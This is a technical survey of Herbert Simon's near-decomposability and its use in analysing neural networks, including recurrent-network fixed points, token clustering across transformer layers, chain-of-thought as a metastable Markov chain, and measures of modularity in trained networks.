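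One alternative explanation is that modularity arises because the environment keeps recombining the same problems. This doesn't require modular organisms to evolve faster in general. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated networks under goals that kept changing but were made of the same subgoals. These networks became modular, whereas a fixed goal usually produced non-modular ones.

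Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson, in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), evolved modular networks without changing the goal. They selected for good performance and low connection costs, and the resulting networks had fewer links between parts that didn't need them. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions for an organism in a constant environment. Both experiments measured modularity by the density of links, using versions of Q, so they are evidence about structure, not time scales.

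Simon's 1962 paper gives another explanation, which does not require selection. Parts often use up their capacity for strong interaction when they combine, so they form blocks with only weak links between them, whether or not this benefits the whole. For example, an oxygen atom can form two bonds. Once two of these atoms have joined, neither has any left, and the resulting molecules can interact only through weaker forces. Electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges cancel out within small bodies, so gravity dominates between stars. In social life, time has a similar effect, because a person can be a close friend to only a few people.

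### A property of the world, or of what people study

Simon considered whether scientists might find hierarchy everywhere because they can't see anything else. Complex systems without it might "escape our observation and our understanding", since describing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. He did not settle the question. The evolutionary argument convinced him that the world really is largely hierarchical, but he allowed that this might not be the whole explanation.

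The evidence favours the view that molecules really are nearly decomposable, since the difference in energy between a covalent bond and a hydrogen bond doesn't depend on what chemists are able to understand. In other systems, it is easier to mistake the groups a method produces for real structure. Newman and Girvan warn that their algorithms always find some division into groups, even in completely random networks.

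*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (Yang, 2025) accepts that most complex things are nearly decomposable, but observes that the matrices of real systems usually aren't nearly block-diagonal like the one for Simon's building. Yang therefore splits a matrix into several, one for each order of magnitude of interaction, and looks for groups in each. The analyst chooses where one order ends and the next begins, based on knowledge of the field and the accuracy required. This makes the method useful for practical problems, but the method can't show that the levels exist independently of those choices.

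Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's lecture, called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". Complex systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy. Simon hoped that these mattered less than the others, but Cilliers pointed out that the cross-cutting connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way.

The same question arises in one of Simon's footnotes, which discusses the physicist Walter Elsasser's argument that the microscopic details of a cell's proteins gradually affect its behaviour at every level. Simon replied that one can separate the details that control slow development from those that control fast metabolism. This is a good reply if the cell is nearly decomposable, but the theorem assumes near-decomposability and so can't establish it.

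A fairer sample would consist of systems that researchers chose before knowing whether the systems could be divided into blocks. Researchers would then test whether a few aggregates predict each system's later behaviour better than the same number of aggregates taken from arbitrary groups. Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison in their power-grid simulation, but they had built the grid from three copies of a smaller one.

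### What philosophers have made of decomposition

Wimsatt brought near-decomposability into philosophical discussions of complexity in 1972, according to Weinberger. His *Complexity and Organization* asks whether different ways of dividing a system give the same parts. In a piece of granite, the boundaries between regions of different density largely coincide with those between regions of different chemical composition. In a fruit fly, divisions by organ, cell type and chemical process overlap and cut across each other. A system may therefore be nearly decomposable for one set of variables, while the interactions that explain some other behaviour run across all the resulting blocks.

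William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), treat decomposition as a strategy that scientists adopt before they know whether it is justified. Researchers assume that a system has separable parts, look for the part responsible for some activity, and revise the assumption when it fails. Biochemists at first attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, zymase, and later discovered that it involves a system of linked reactions. On this view, a false assumption of near-decomposability can still be productive, because researchers can learn from how it fails which interactions they left out. The strategy also makes Simon's worry more concrete, since scientists who always start by looking for parts will tend to keep whatever parts they find.

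Charles Rathkopf argued in 2018 that some systems can't be decomposed, and that network models are especially useful for explaining them. Such a model can use the overall pattern of contacts to explain how a disease spreads, without assigning a separate job to each part. Weinberger cites this as an argument that certain network explanations are not causal or mechanistic. Daniel Burnston replied to arguments of this type in 2019. He thinks they refute only the idea that one can describe each part's function with little reference to its surroundings. A brain area may do different things in different contexts, but researchers can still decompose the system within each context.

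This disagreement is partly about which sense of modularity an explanation requires. Burnston defends the idea of parts with their own functions, and a part can have its own function while interacting strongly with its neighbours. Weinberger's point about time scales also applies, because the claim that a system can't be decomposed is incomplete unless it specifies a time period.

In *Mind Embodied and Embedded*, John Haugeland focused on the simplicity of links rather than their strength. He held that components meet at interfaces, where the interactions that matter are well defined, reliable and relatively simple. He argued that the connections between brain, body and surroundings are too rich to count as interfaces, so the mind is not a separate component located in the brain.

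An interface can be narrow but carry a strong influence, as a light switch does, or be wide but consist of many weak links. In Simon's building, heat leaks through many places in a wall, but once each room has settled to a single temperature, the flow depends only on those temperatures. The many weak links then act as one narrow interface, so the coupling is both weak and narrow.

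## Neural networks with a state that evolves: recurrence, depth and generated text

Simon and Ando's theorem describes what happens when a rule acts on a system many times. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted links, and training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task. The theorem can apply to a trained network only if something in the network, or in how people use it, repeats often enough for fast and slow changes to separate.

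There are three obvious candidates for a neural network state that evolves. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at every time step. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes a text through a stack of layers, so depth can stand in for time. A language model that writes out its reasoning moves from one statement to the next.

| | Recurrent network | Layers of a transformer | Written reasoning |
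|---|---|---|---|
| State | activity of every unit | one vector for each piece of text | the latest statement |
| One step | a time step | a layer | the next statement |
| Candidate blocks | groups of units | pieces of text with similar vectors | statements with easy steps between them |
| Coupling | links between groups | attention to other groups | chance of a hard step |
| Fast change | activity approaches a stored pattern | vectors gather into clusters | wandering among similar statements |
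| Slow change | drift of the stored value | merging of clusters | arrival at a new idea |
| Aggregate variable | the stored value | position of each cluster | the current cluster |
| Status of the conditions | slow modes found, weak coupling not shown | proved in simplified models | assumed |

### Recurrent networks near a fixed point

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks of a kind that psychologists and neuroscientists give to humans and animals. Without the noise they added in training, the rule for the activities h, written as a column, is

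h(t+1) = 0.8h(t) + 0.2σ(Wh(t) + b).

Here W contains the weights of the links between units, and b combines the outside input with a constant for each unit. In most of the networks, the function σ is ln(1 + eˣ), which is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x.

This rule is nonlinear, but the input stays constant during each period of a task, such as the delay between a stimulus and the response. Within a period, one can look for fixed points, which are activities that the rule leaves unchanged. A small deviation d from a fixed point then follows a linear rule:

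d(t+1) ≈ Jd(t), J = 0.8I + 0.2DW.

D is a diagonal matrix with the slope of σ for each unit. J takes the place of P, but its entries can be negative and nothing is conserved, so we need the general version of the theorem for linear systems. A unit without incoming links loses a fifth of any disturbance at each step, but links between units can make a disturbance last much longer. If DW has an eigenvalue of 0.99, J has an eigenvalue of 0.998, and the corresponding pattern has a relaxation time of 500 steps.

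The coupling depends on the slopes in D as well as the weights. The slope of ln(1 + eˣ) is 0.018 at x = −4 and 0.982 at x = 4, so a link with the same weight has 55 times as much effect on an active unit as on a nearly silent one. The coupling between two groups of units can therefore change from weak to strong during a task.

### Slow modes without blocks

In one of the tasks, the network receives a direction on a circle, the stimulus disappears, and after a delay the network must respond in the same direction. Driscoll and colleagues found that during the delay, activity approached a ring of nearly fixed points. Disturbances that moved it off the ring faded, while those along the ring neither grew nor faded. After a short settling time, a single angle was therefore enough to describe what the 256-unit network was storing.

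This is time-scale separation with one aggregate variable, but it doesn't require near-decomposability. Suppose 100 units have preferred directions spaced evenly around a circle, and the link between units i and j has weight

0.02 cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

If σ is replaced with a straight line of slope 1, J has the eigenvalue 1 for two patterns and 0.8 for all the others. The activity in those two patterns persists, so two numbers describe it, and the rest disappears within a few dozen steps. But if the circle is cut in half, each unit's links to the other half are as strong in total as its links to its own half. Grouping opposite arcs together keeps more of the link strength inside the group for units in the middle of each arc, but units next to a boundary still have about half of theirs outside it. Finding slow modes therefore doesn't show that a network has weakly linked blocks, although such blocks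 do produce slow modes.

Driscoll and colleagues found groups of units by calculating how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli in each task period, then grouping units with similar profiles. When they switched off one group, performance fell on tasks with a delayed response, because the ring no longer turned towards the directions that drive the output. The stimulus periods of the same tasks hardly changed. The groups appeared even though any unit could connect to any other and training did not encourage modularity.

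These results concern functional modularity, since they identify what each group does but not how strongly the groups are linked. Not every network had such groups. When activities could be negative as well as positive, the same computations appeared in combinations of units rather than in separate units.

The fixed points suggest another reason why the computations hardly interfered with each other. Fixed points for one task often persisted while the network performed another, but the network's activity stayed in a different region, closer to the fixed points used for the current task. Interpolating between the inputs for two tasks often moved the same fixed points smoothly from one arrangement to the other. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs. Motifs can be separate because they operate in different regions of activity, even if they all use strongly linked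 units.

Regions of activity could be blocks of states in a Markov chain. In two tasks that required remembering a category, the network had two stable points, one for each category. Noise might occasionally push the activity from the region around one point to the region around the other, and the probability of this happening in a single step would be the coupling between the blocks. Driscoll and colleagues ran their analyses without noise, so their results don't include that probability.

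Motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. After training on one task that used the opposite of the stimulus direction and another that required memory, a network could quickly learn a task that combined the two. Training on the new task changed only the weights of its input and left W unchanged. If the earlier tasks lacked the "opposite direction" motif, learning was much slower or failed.

Newer work has returned to the same 15 tasks. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026), a network's activity at first collapsed to a single point, but settled on a ring as one input was gradually changed. This agrees with the earlier account of how these networks store a direction. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) is more relevant to coupling. It compares two linear networks that have the same eigenvalues and the same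 activity from a chosen starting state, but only one has a link from y to x.

A one-way link doesn't change the eigenvalues, as with the small country and the world economy. Suppose x keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, y keeps 0.5, and y starts at zero. A link of any strength from y to x then has no effect until something disturbs y, so an analyst who has only the activity and the eigenvalues can't tell whether x and y are independent. Applying small disturbances, at least in calculation, gives more information. In a 256-unit network, their effects followed pathways that spanned the delay in the memory tasks, but stayed comparatively local in tasks with an immediate response.

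### Layers as time in a transformer

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. In every layer, self-attention adds a weighted average of the tokens' vectors to each vector, usually giving the largest weights to the tokens most relevant to it. A feedforward network then changes each vector separately.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, studied a much simpler system. Each token is a point xᵢ on a sphere, and the weight it gives to token j is

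aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ).

The product xᵢ·xⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two tokens, and the constant β sets how strongly attention favours tokens that are close. Token i moves along the sphere in the direction of the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ. In the version with separate layers, one layer corresponds to one unit of time.

Each token's attention weights add up to 1, as the entries in each row of P do. So if the tokens form clusters, the coupling is the largest total weight that any token has on tokens outside its cluster. Unlike the walls in Simon's building, these weights change as the system evolves. For two clusters of equal size and β = 4, the model gives the following values.

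| Angle between the clusters | Attention given to the other cluster | Time to close the next 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 120° | 0.25% | about 50 |
| 90° | 1.8% | about 6.5 |
| 60° | 12% | about 1.7 |

The clusters stay almost still at first and then merge quickly, because the links between them strengthen as they get closer. With β = 8, narrowing the gap from 120° to 90° takes about 12,000 units of time instead of 50. In a nearly decomposable linear chain, by contrast, the slow exchange between two blocks removes the same fraction of their difference at every step.

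Geshkovski and colleagues proved that such a plateau exists when the tokens start in several small caps on the sphere that are far enough apart. By a time T₁, the tokens in each cap have almost merged, and they remain in their clusters until at least

T₂ = (r/n) exp((1 − α)β),

where n is the number of tokens, r measures the size of the caps, and α is the largest cosine between points in different caps, after slightly enlarging the caps. For five tokens, r = 0.01, β = 20 and caps at least a right angle apart, T₁ is at most about 190 and T₂ is at least about 970,000. In between, the positions of the clusters are enough to describe the positions of all the tokens.

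Their simulation of five tokens on a circle with β = 4 followed the same pattern. Two clusters formed by about time 9, and the first tokens left their cap at about time 356. The theorem's conditions can't hold for five tokens at β = 4, whatever their positions, so metastability (a long stay near a state that isn't permanent) also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover.

Later work filled in the rest of the history. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, found three phases for very many tokens and large β:

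- In a time that doesn't depend on β, the tokens approach a subspace determined by the weights, with hardly any influence on each other.
- In a time proportional to β, they either gather into clusters or spread out, depending on the weights.
- In a time that grows exponentially with β, the clusters merge, usually starting with the closest pair.

The second phase shows that attention doesn't always produce clusters. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes the merging of clusters, when they do form, as a staircase in which an energy measure stays constant for long periods and jumps suddenly whenever two clusters join. Under suitable assumptions, the final state is a single cluster. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, proved that the tokens approach it exponentially fast. A long plateau is still possible because the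 exponential rate can be extremely small. Geshkovski and colleagues note that the rate is this small at large β for tokens that start within one hemisphere.

### From simplified models to trained transformers

Bruno and colleagues leave out the feedforward part, and they expect its effect to depend on how strong it is relative to attention. They also use the same weights in every layer and let every token attend to every other, whereas a model that generates text normally lets each token attend only to itself and earlier ones. Using the same weights in every layer may matter less for clustering itself, since a minimal model with changing attention in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) can still have metastable clusters.

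*Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noise from random weights prevents tokens from collapsing into one cluster. For two tokens, opposite positions on the sphere can even become attracting. This result applies to a transformer before training, when its weights are still random.

*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) included training, though only of a simplified feedforward part. The training objective penalised large weights and poor results after the last layer. The best solution under this objective let attention gather the tokens in the early layers, left them clustered through most of the depth, and used the feedforward part near the end. After a single training step, the tokens already left the clustered state in the last layers.

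If that also happens in real transformers, describing the tokens by their cluster positions could work in the middle layers and fail just before the output. But Isobe and colleagues measure the distance from the clustered state by an energy that also rises when a whole cluster turns away from the direction attention favours. A rise in this energy doesn't necessarily mean that the tokens separate, so one position per cluster might still be enough.

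The evidence from trained transformers is more limited. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) describes a 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with some of its weights restricted to fit the paper's theory. In the later layers, groups of tokens moved in similar directions, even with the feedforward part included. Tokens clustered similarly in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, without any restriction on its weights. Geshkovski and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which the tokens of trained transformers became more alike with depth. Practitioners usually regard this as a defect because the tokens then carry less information.

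These observations support the claim that tokens gather into clusters, but they don't show that the clusters stay apart for much longer than they take to form. A model with 24 layers may be too shallow for this to matter. If T₂ is in the hundreds or more, the model produces its output long before the clusters merge, and it matters more whether the tokens inside each cluster become similar enough within the available layers. Even if they do, the clusters depend on the text, so a new input can produce a different set of blocks.

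### Written reasoning as a Markov chain

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, model this as a Markov chain that they assume is nearly decomposable. Each state is a statement, such as a sentence or a mathematical expression. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements with roughly the same meaning into dense clusters. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another, and each has a probability proportional to a small number ε.

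In this report's terms, the clusters are the blocks, and the coupling is the total probability of hard steps from a single statement, which is at most a fixed multiple of ε. Kim and colleagues also assume that each cluster (more precisely, its stochastic complement) settles quickly.

Suppose there are K clusters of about M statements each, and that reaching the answer takes a number of hard steps proportional to K. Once the chain has settled within a cluster, it spends about 1/M of its time at a statement from which a hard step is possible, and it takes that step with a probability of about ε. Leaving one cluster therefore takes about M/ε steps, and the expected time to reach the answer is about

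KM/ε,

apart from constants and logarithms. With ten clusters of 100 statements and ε = 0.00001, this comes to 10 million steps per cluster and 100 million in all. No one lets a language model reason for that long, so the formula is more informative about how the time changes with K, M and ε than about its actual length.

The theorem applies only when ε is below a limit proportional to 1/(M(log M)⁴), which is about 0.00002 for M = 100 if the constant of proportionality is 1. An ε of 0.001 would be far above that limit, but the chain could still have blocks, because the limit comes from the method of proof.

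Kim and colleagues call this a toy model, and they don't test its conditions on the output of a language model. Their "pretrained model" is a table of transition probabilities that training recovers from pairs of consecutive statements, and it chooses each statement using only the one before. A real language model can use everything it has written so far, so its full state is the whole text. The text grows at every step and never returns to an earlier state, so the chain has no equilibrium inside a block. To apply the theorem, one would first have to group different texts into one state and check that the differences between them have little effect on the next step.

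### A smaller chain of clusters

Kim and colleagues define a reduced chain with one state per cluster. Let μ(x) be the share of statement x in the internal equilibrium of cluster C. The reduced chain's probability of moving from C to another cluster D is

q(C, D) = Σₓ μ(x)² × the probability that a chain starting at x reaches D before it returns to x,

where the sum covers all statements x in C. For the original four-state chain, this gives 0.00968 from block A to block B and 0.00981 back, which is closer to the exact long-run rates than the 0.01 from Courtois's procedure.

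With more than two blocks, the rules can give very different rates. If the only way from A to C is through B, Courtois's rate from A to C is zero, because no single step leads there. The reduced chain's rate is positive, because the reasoning can reach C before it returns to its starting statement in A. The reduced chain therefore accurately shows which clusters the reasoning is likely to reach, but not the actual steps between them.

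The paper uses a similar idea to explain distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. One statement represents each cluster, and the small model trains on the transitions between these representatives. Once time is sped up to remove the long waits, the small model finds a path between clusters in about K steps or fewer, whatever the value of ε. It needs K² parameters instead of (KM)². The path contains only the hard steps, so another model has to fill in the easy ones.

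### Search, and how far it has to look

The difference in time scales can also be used to find the hard steps. The search starts several walks from the same statement and runs them long enough to explore its cluster, but not long enough to leave it. The statements they visit define the cluster. The walks then continue, and the first step that takes one of them out of the cluster is a hard step. Repeating this from many starting points finds all the hard steps with high probability.

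The search takes about as long as solving one problem without it. Afterwards, a record of the hard steps can guide the model, or further training can make those steps more likely. Kim and colleagues prove that both methods can raise ε nearly to the limit in their theorem, and the expected time to an answer falls in proportion. The steps inside clusters hardly change. Training of this kind speeds up the reasoning by strengthening the links between blocks, so it also brings the chain closer to the point where the theory no longer guarantees that the blocks describe it well.

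Making every unlikely step more likely would not work as well, because some unlikely steps stay inside a cluster. Kim and colleagues turn this observation into a result about the limits of local search. They add a task in which the reasoner must also calculate a value that depends only on the hard steps along its path. The task is easy with access to the whole chain, but a broad class of gradient-based learners can't solve it with a number of queries polynomial in K, even with full information about the statements near that path.

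The proof uses chains that look the same near the path but have different clusters. A researcher looking for blocks in the output of a real language model would face a similar difficulty. A rare transition might introduce a new idea or just repeat the previous one in an unusual way. The researcher can't tell which from the transition's probability alone, because the answer depends on whether the text soon returns to the statements it came from.

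## Do weak links explain clear high-level descriptions of trained networks?

Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its output. Sometimes they can replace thousands of weights with a short description, for example that the network stores one angle, or that it adds two numbers on a circle. Near-decomposability offers an explanation of why such descriptions exist:

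1. The parts of a trained network fall into weakly coupled blocks.
2. Detail inside a block fades, or doesn't matter outside the block.
3. One variable per block is therefore enough to predict what the network does.
4. The descriptions that researchers find use these variables.

Simon's building meets all four conditions, with rooms as the blocks and their temperatures as the variables. In a trained network, each condition could fail separately. A network might have weakly coupled blocks, but its best description might use variables that each span several blocks. It might also have a clear description without having weakly coupled blocks.

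### How much weight leaves a group of neurons

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated the absolute value of each weight in a trained network as the strength of the link between two neurons. They used an algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 clusters, keeping the weight between clusters as low as it could. For each cluster, they divided the weight of the links leaving it by the total weight attached to its neurons, counting each link inside the cluster twice, once for each end. The n-cut is the sum of these 12 fractions, so dividing it by 12 gives the average share of weight that leaves a cluster.

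As a control, they shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the procedure. The table shows some of their results, converted to average shares. "Pruned" means the researchers removed most of the weights towards the end of training, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large set of photographs.

| Network | Weight leaving a cluster | After shuffling |
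|---|---|---|
| small network, MNIST | 84% | 85% |
| the same with dropout, pruned | 70% | 77% |
| the same with a penalty on total weight, pruned | 84% | 23% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24% | 24% |

Most of these networks are slightly easier to divide than their shuffled versions, but none is close to having separate blocks. The shares are a lower limit on the coupling ε, because they are averages and ε is the largest share for any single neuron. The lowest share, 24 per cent, is eight times the coupling of the four-state chain. Even if every cluster settled in a single step, the ratio ε/(1 − λ) would be at least 0.24.

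Inception-V3 has the lowest share mainly because its designers built it from parallel branches, which is also why shuffling hardly changes the figure. The penalty on total weight has the opposite effect, leaving a network much harder to divide than a random arrangement of the same weights, probably because randomly placed links leave some small groups almost cut off. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used the same measure, described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

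The share also depends on the number of clusters. For the pruned MNIST network with dropout, it falls from 70 per cent with 12 clusters to 46 per cent with four and 17 per cent with two. But the shuffled networks also have a share of about 16 per cent with two clusters, so the low figure is not evidence about what the network learned. One way to get a low share when splitting any layered network in two is to separate the early layers from the late ones.

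### Networks trained to have separate parts

Researchers can deliberately train a network to have weaker coupling. Filan and colleagues assigned the hidden neurons of a small network to ten random groups before training, then strengthened the links within each group and weakened the others. After training and pruning on MNIST, links leaving the average cluster held 48 per cent of its link weight, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling. The network was as accurate as before. The same method had little effect on convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image.

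Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, studied networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The tasks were set in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles; another added a third dimension; in the last, the agent had to walk to the correct one of two keys. The network choosing the actions had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

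The researchers gave each neuron a position on a plane and penalised links according to their strength and length. They also periodically swapped neurons within a layer to shorten the strongest links. As the penalty increased, the networks separated into modules, one for each axis of movement. For example, the horizontal positions of the goal and obstacles fed the left and right actions, and the vertical positions fed up and down. With a strong penalty, the modules in both obstacle tasks had no links between them, which makes those networks completely decomposable. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identified the correct key.

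Soligo and colleagues then disabled individual modules by setting all their weights to −50. This reduced forward and backward movements by 83 per cent in one network, and up and down movements by 95 per cent in another. In a less strongly penalised network, disabling one module reduced up and down movements by 91 per cent, while disabling the other reduced left and right movements by only 42 per cent. Reversing the signs of a module's weights was more harmful than disabling it, because the agent then moved the wrong way. In the key task, up and down actions led to 37 successes for each failure before the reversal and 103 failures for each success after it.

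In these networks, weakly linked blocks and clear descriptions do go together. However, the separation reduced the success rate, which had dropped by about 12 per cent in the obstacle tasks and 0.8 per cent in the key task by the time modules appeared. The tasks also suit this kind of division, because horizontal and vertical movement are nearly separate problems. The results show that training can produce readable blocks in such cases, but they leave open whether ordinary training does so.

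### Separate components for separate answers

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, started from what a network does instead of how its neurons are linked. In networks that sort inputs into classes, they looked for one component per class, each a copy of the original network with some units removed. Each component scored its own class, and the class with the highest score was the combined answer.

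The researchers counted a decomposition as successful if it met two conditions. First, the components' combined answer had to agree with the original network's near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input can change the class. They approximated this region by the 20 per cent of inputs for which the original network's top two scores were closest, and allowed at most 10 per cent disagreement, including a margin for sampling error. Second, the components had to be different from each other and smaller than the original. Any two could share at most half of the units that appeared in either, and each had to lose at least 30 per cent of its units.

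Only one of the four combinations of network and task met all these conditions. A small version of the language model BERT, sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, had 5.2 per cent disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.36. The same type of network failed when sorting news articles into four classes, with 21 per cent disagreement. Two image classifiers, a ResNet-34 and a DeiT-small, also failed. The paper's abstract contrasts language transformers, which "largely preserve" their boundaries, with vision models, but this contrast is based on success in only one of the two language tasks.

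The definition needs both parts. An existing pruning method gave only 1 per cent disagreement on the encyclopedia task, but its components had an overlap of 0.99, so all 14 were nearly the same network.

Even the successful case is weak evidence for blocks. Each component kept half of the units. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of all units and together cover three-quarters, so their overlap, the ratio of the two, would be about 0.33. The measured overlap of 0.36 is slightly higher and means that more than half of the units in one component also belong to the other. The components are therefore overlapping selections from one network and don't divide it into separate parts. The test also runs each component separately, so it doesn't measure how strongly units in one affect units in another when the original network runs.

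### Neurons or directions

All these tests treat neurons, or channels of neurons, as the smallest parts. But a quantity can also be spread over many neurons, as a sum or difference of their activities. Whether a system has weakly linked blocks can depend entirely on which quantities are treated as its parts.

Suppose each of two units keeps 0.7 of its activity at every step and passes 0.2 of it to the other. The sum of their activities is then multiplied by 0.9 at each step and the difference by 0.5, so neither the sum nor the difference affects the other. The system is completely decomposable when described by these two quantities, even though the units themselves are clearly linked.

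Any linear rule with distinct eigenvalues separates into uncoupled variables when its modes are used as the variables. So if any linear change of variables is allowed, a network nearly always has weakly coupled blocks near a fixed point, and their presence can't explain why some networks are easier to describe than others.

Nonlinear functions make the choice of variables less arbitrary. Many networks apply a function that replaces each neuron's negative activity with zero. If two neurons have activities (1, 1) or (3, −1), the sum is 2 in both cases. The function turns these pairs into (1, 1) and (3, 0), whose sums are 2 and 3. The new sum depends on the old difference, so the sum and difference no longer develop separately. Neurons have a special status in such a network because the function acts on each one separately.

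Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared three ways of dividing a network's activity. The first assigns whole neurons to different functions. The second rotates the space of activities first, so each function can use a combination of neurons. The third, which is the most flexible, also allows limited stretching and shearing.

The researchers applied these divisions to recurrent networks with 256 units, trained on 11 tasks similar to those Driscoll and colleagues used. They removed the activity in one subspace at every time step and measured the network's accuracy on two tasks. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if that is negative. If removing one subspace lowers accuracy on its own task by 60 percentage points and on the other by 10, while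 removing the second lowers accuracy on its own task by 50 and on the other by 5, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The next table gives the results for two tasks that have little in common: pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Activities were always positive in one type of network but could also be negative in the other.

| Division | Positive activities | Positive and negative activities |
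|---|---|---|
| groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| stretched and sheared subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The second type of network has parts that can be disabled separately, but finding them requires a suitable change of variables. A researcher who looked only at neurons would conclude that the network isn't modular. This agrees with the earlier finding that such networks compute with combinations of units.

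The flexible division did not succeed when one task contained the other or when both used the same central computation. In those cases, the best index was about 0.05 or lower for every type of network. In another experiment, networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned division had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random divisions with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for divisions learned from shuffled answers. These controls make it unlikely that the method creates separate functions where none exist.

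The evidence from larger networks is less direct, because Saha and colleagues used ablation only for the recurrent ones. For image models, they checked which images were closest to each other in a subspace. In the image transformer Swin-Base, the stretched and sheared "style" subspace retrieved 16 times as many images in the same style as the "content" subspace did, and the content subspace retrieved 5 times as many images with the same content. With groups of neurons instead of subspaces, both ratios were close to 1. Language models gave a similar result for grammar and meaning. These tests show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the network processes them separately.

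Even the ablation results concern functional modularity, not coupling. The index measures how removing a subspace affects performance, and the recurrent networks performed only one task at a time. Two subspaces could therefore score as modular because the network never needed both at once, even if activity in one would spread to the other.

### A single pass has no time to settle

A feedforward network uses each layer once, usually with different weights from the layer before, so a block has no internal equilibrium to approach. Detail within a block can still be irrelevant, for the same reason as in lumpable systems.

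Suppose a layer has 512 neurons with activities h, and everything after it depends only on hW, where W is a table of weights with 128 columns. A change d in the activities has no effect on later layers if dW = 0, and there are at least 384 independent changes of this kind. They have no effect because they leave hW unchanged, not because they fade, so this holds however strongly the neurons influence the 128 numbers in hW.

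A network that learned modular addition is a good test case, because researchers know its algorithm unusually well. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network represented each number by the sine and cosine of angles such as 2πka/113, for a handful of frequencies k. It combined these into the sine and cosine of 2πk(a + b)/113, using identities such as

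cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Each possible answer c then received a score close to a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the frequencies. Every term is largest when c is the correct answer.

The 12,769 pairs of inputs form 113 groups of 113 pairs with the same sum modulo 113. Once the network has computed the angle for a + b, all pairs in a group lead to nearly the same scores. The pairs are therefore interchangeable, like the states within a group of a lumpable chain, but only approximately. This is not due to weak links between the inputs, because changing either number alone always changes the correct answer.

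The network does have something like weakly linked blocks at the level of frequencies. Most neurons in its middle layer respond mainly to one frequency, and the contributions of different frequencies are added together only at the end. Weak links may help explain why researchers could study one frequency at a time. But they don't explain why a single angle can describe the many neurons that handle a frequency. The angle is enough because the output depends on those neurons almost entirely through the angle's sine and cosine.

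### Why small weights and small effects can mislead

A small weight can carry a strong influence if the activity passing through it is large. An activity of 100 multiplied by a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as an activity of 1 multiplied by a weight of 1. In networks that replace negative activities with zero, it is even possible to change the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose a neuron has one incoming link from its own cluster and one outgoing link to another cluster, each of weight 1, so that half of its total weight is on the link between clusters. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output the same but reduces that share to about 1 per cent.

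Filan and colleagues standardised the weights to remove this freedom when they trained networks to be clusterable, but not when they measured their ordinary fully connected networks. Their figures describe how the weights are arranged, and a measure based on effects could give different blocks.

A small change in the scores can also change the answer. In a simplified version of the addition network that uses only the frequency 1, with a weight of 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985. If an outside influence lowered the correct answer's score by 0.001 and raised a neighbour's by the same amount, the network would answer wrongly. If the network also uses the frequency 10, the gap to the nearest competitor grows from 0.0015 to 0.15. Weak coupling keeps errors in the scores small, but the answer is reliable only if the gap between the top two scores is larger than their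 combined errors.

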